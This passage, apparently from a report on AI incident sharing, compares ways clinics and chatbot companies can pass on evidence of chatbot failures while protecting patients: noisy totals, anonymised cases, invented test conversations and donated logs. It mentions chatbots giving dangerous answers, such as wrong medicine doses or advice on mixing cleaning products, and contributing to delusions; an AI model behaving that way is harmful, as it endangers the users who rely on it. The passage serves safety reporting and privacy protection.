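| What leaves | What others could learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Totals, without the smallest groups | How often a common failure occurs | Rare failures disappear |
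| Totals with random noise added | The same, with a mathematical limit on what the totals reveal about any one person | Small counts become meaningless |
| An anonymised case | How the failure happened and who stopped it | An unusual story can identify the patient |
| An invented conversation that produces the same bad answer | A test that other companies can run | Nothing about how often it happens or what the user did |
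| A conversation donated by the user | The exact wording, and perhaps the outcome | Few people may volunteer |

Even totals can reveal information about one person. If a clinic reported 14 patients with chatbot-related delusions on Friday and 15 on Saturday, a neighbour who knew who had arrived on Saturday might guess the diagnosis. Adding a random number to each total hides this difference. A random number that is usually between −10 and 10 hardly affects a total of 5,000 but makes a count of three useless. The adjusted totals can therefore help a regulator who wants to know whether a common failure is becoming rarer, but not an engineer looking for a wrong dose of an unusual medicine.

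Engineers need the details of individual cases, but making a record anonymous can remove some of them. Under one standard method in American health privacy law, a clinic removes 18 kinds of identifier, including the exact dates of a patient's care. Without a date, the company may not know which version of the chatbot gave the answer, so the clinic should ask the patient for the version and record it separately. Even with the identifiers removed, a distinctive story could still identify someone in a small town.

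An invented conversation avoids most of these problems. Once staff have found a dangerous answer in a real log, they can write a new conversation about a fictional person and check that the chatbot makes the same mistake. They can then share it with competitors or a public body without passing on anything the user wrote. This works well when the fault lies in a few sentences, as in an answer about mixing cleaning products. It works less well when the chatbot has drawn on months of a user's personal history, because a shorter, fictional version may not produce the same answer. The company would then have to ask the user for permission to share the original.
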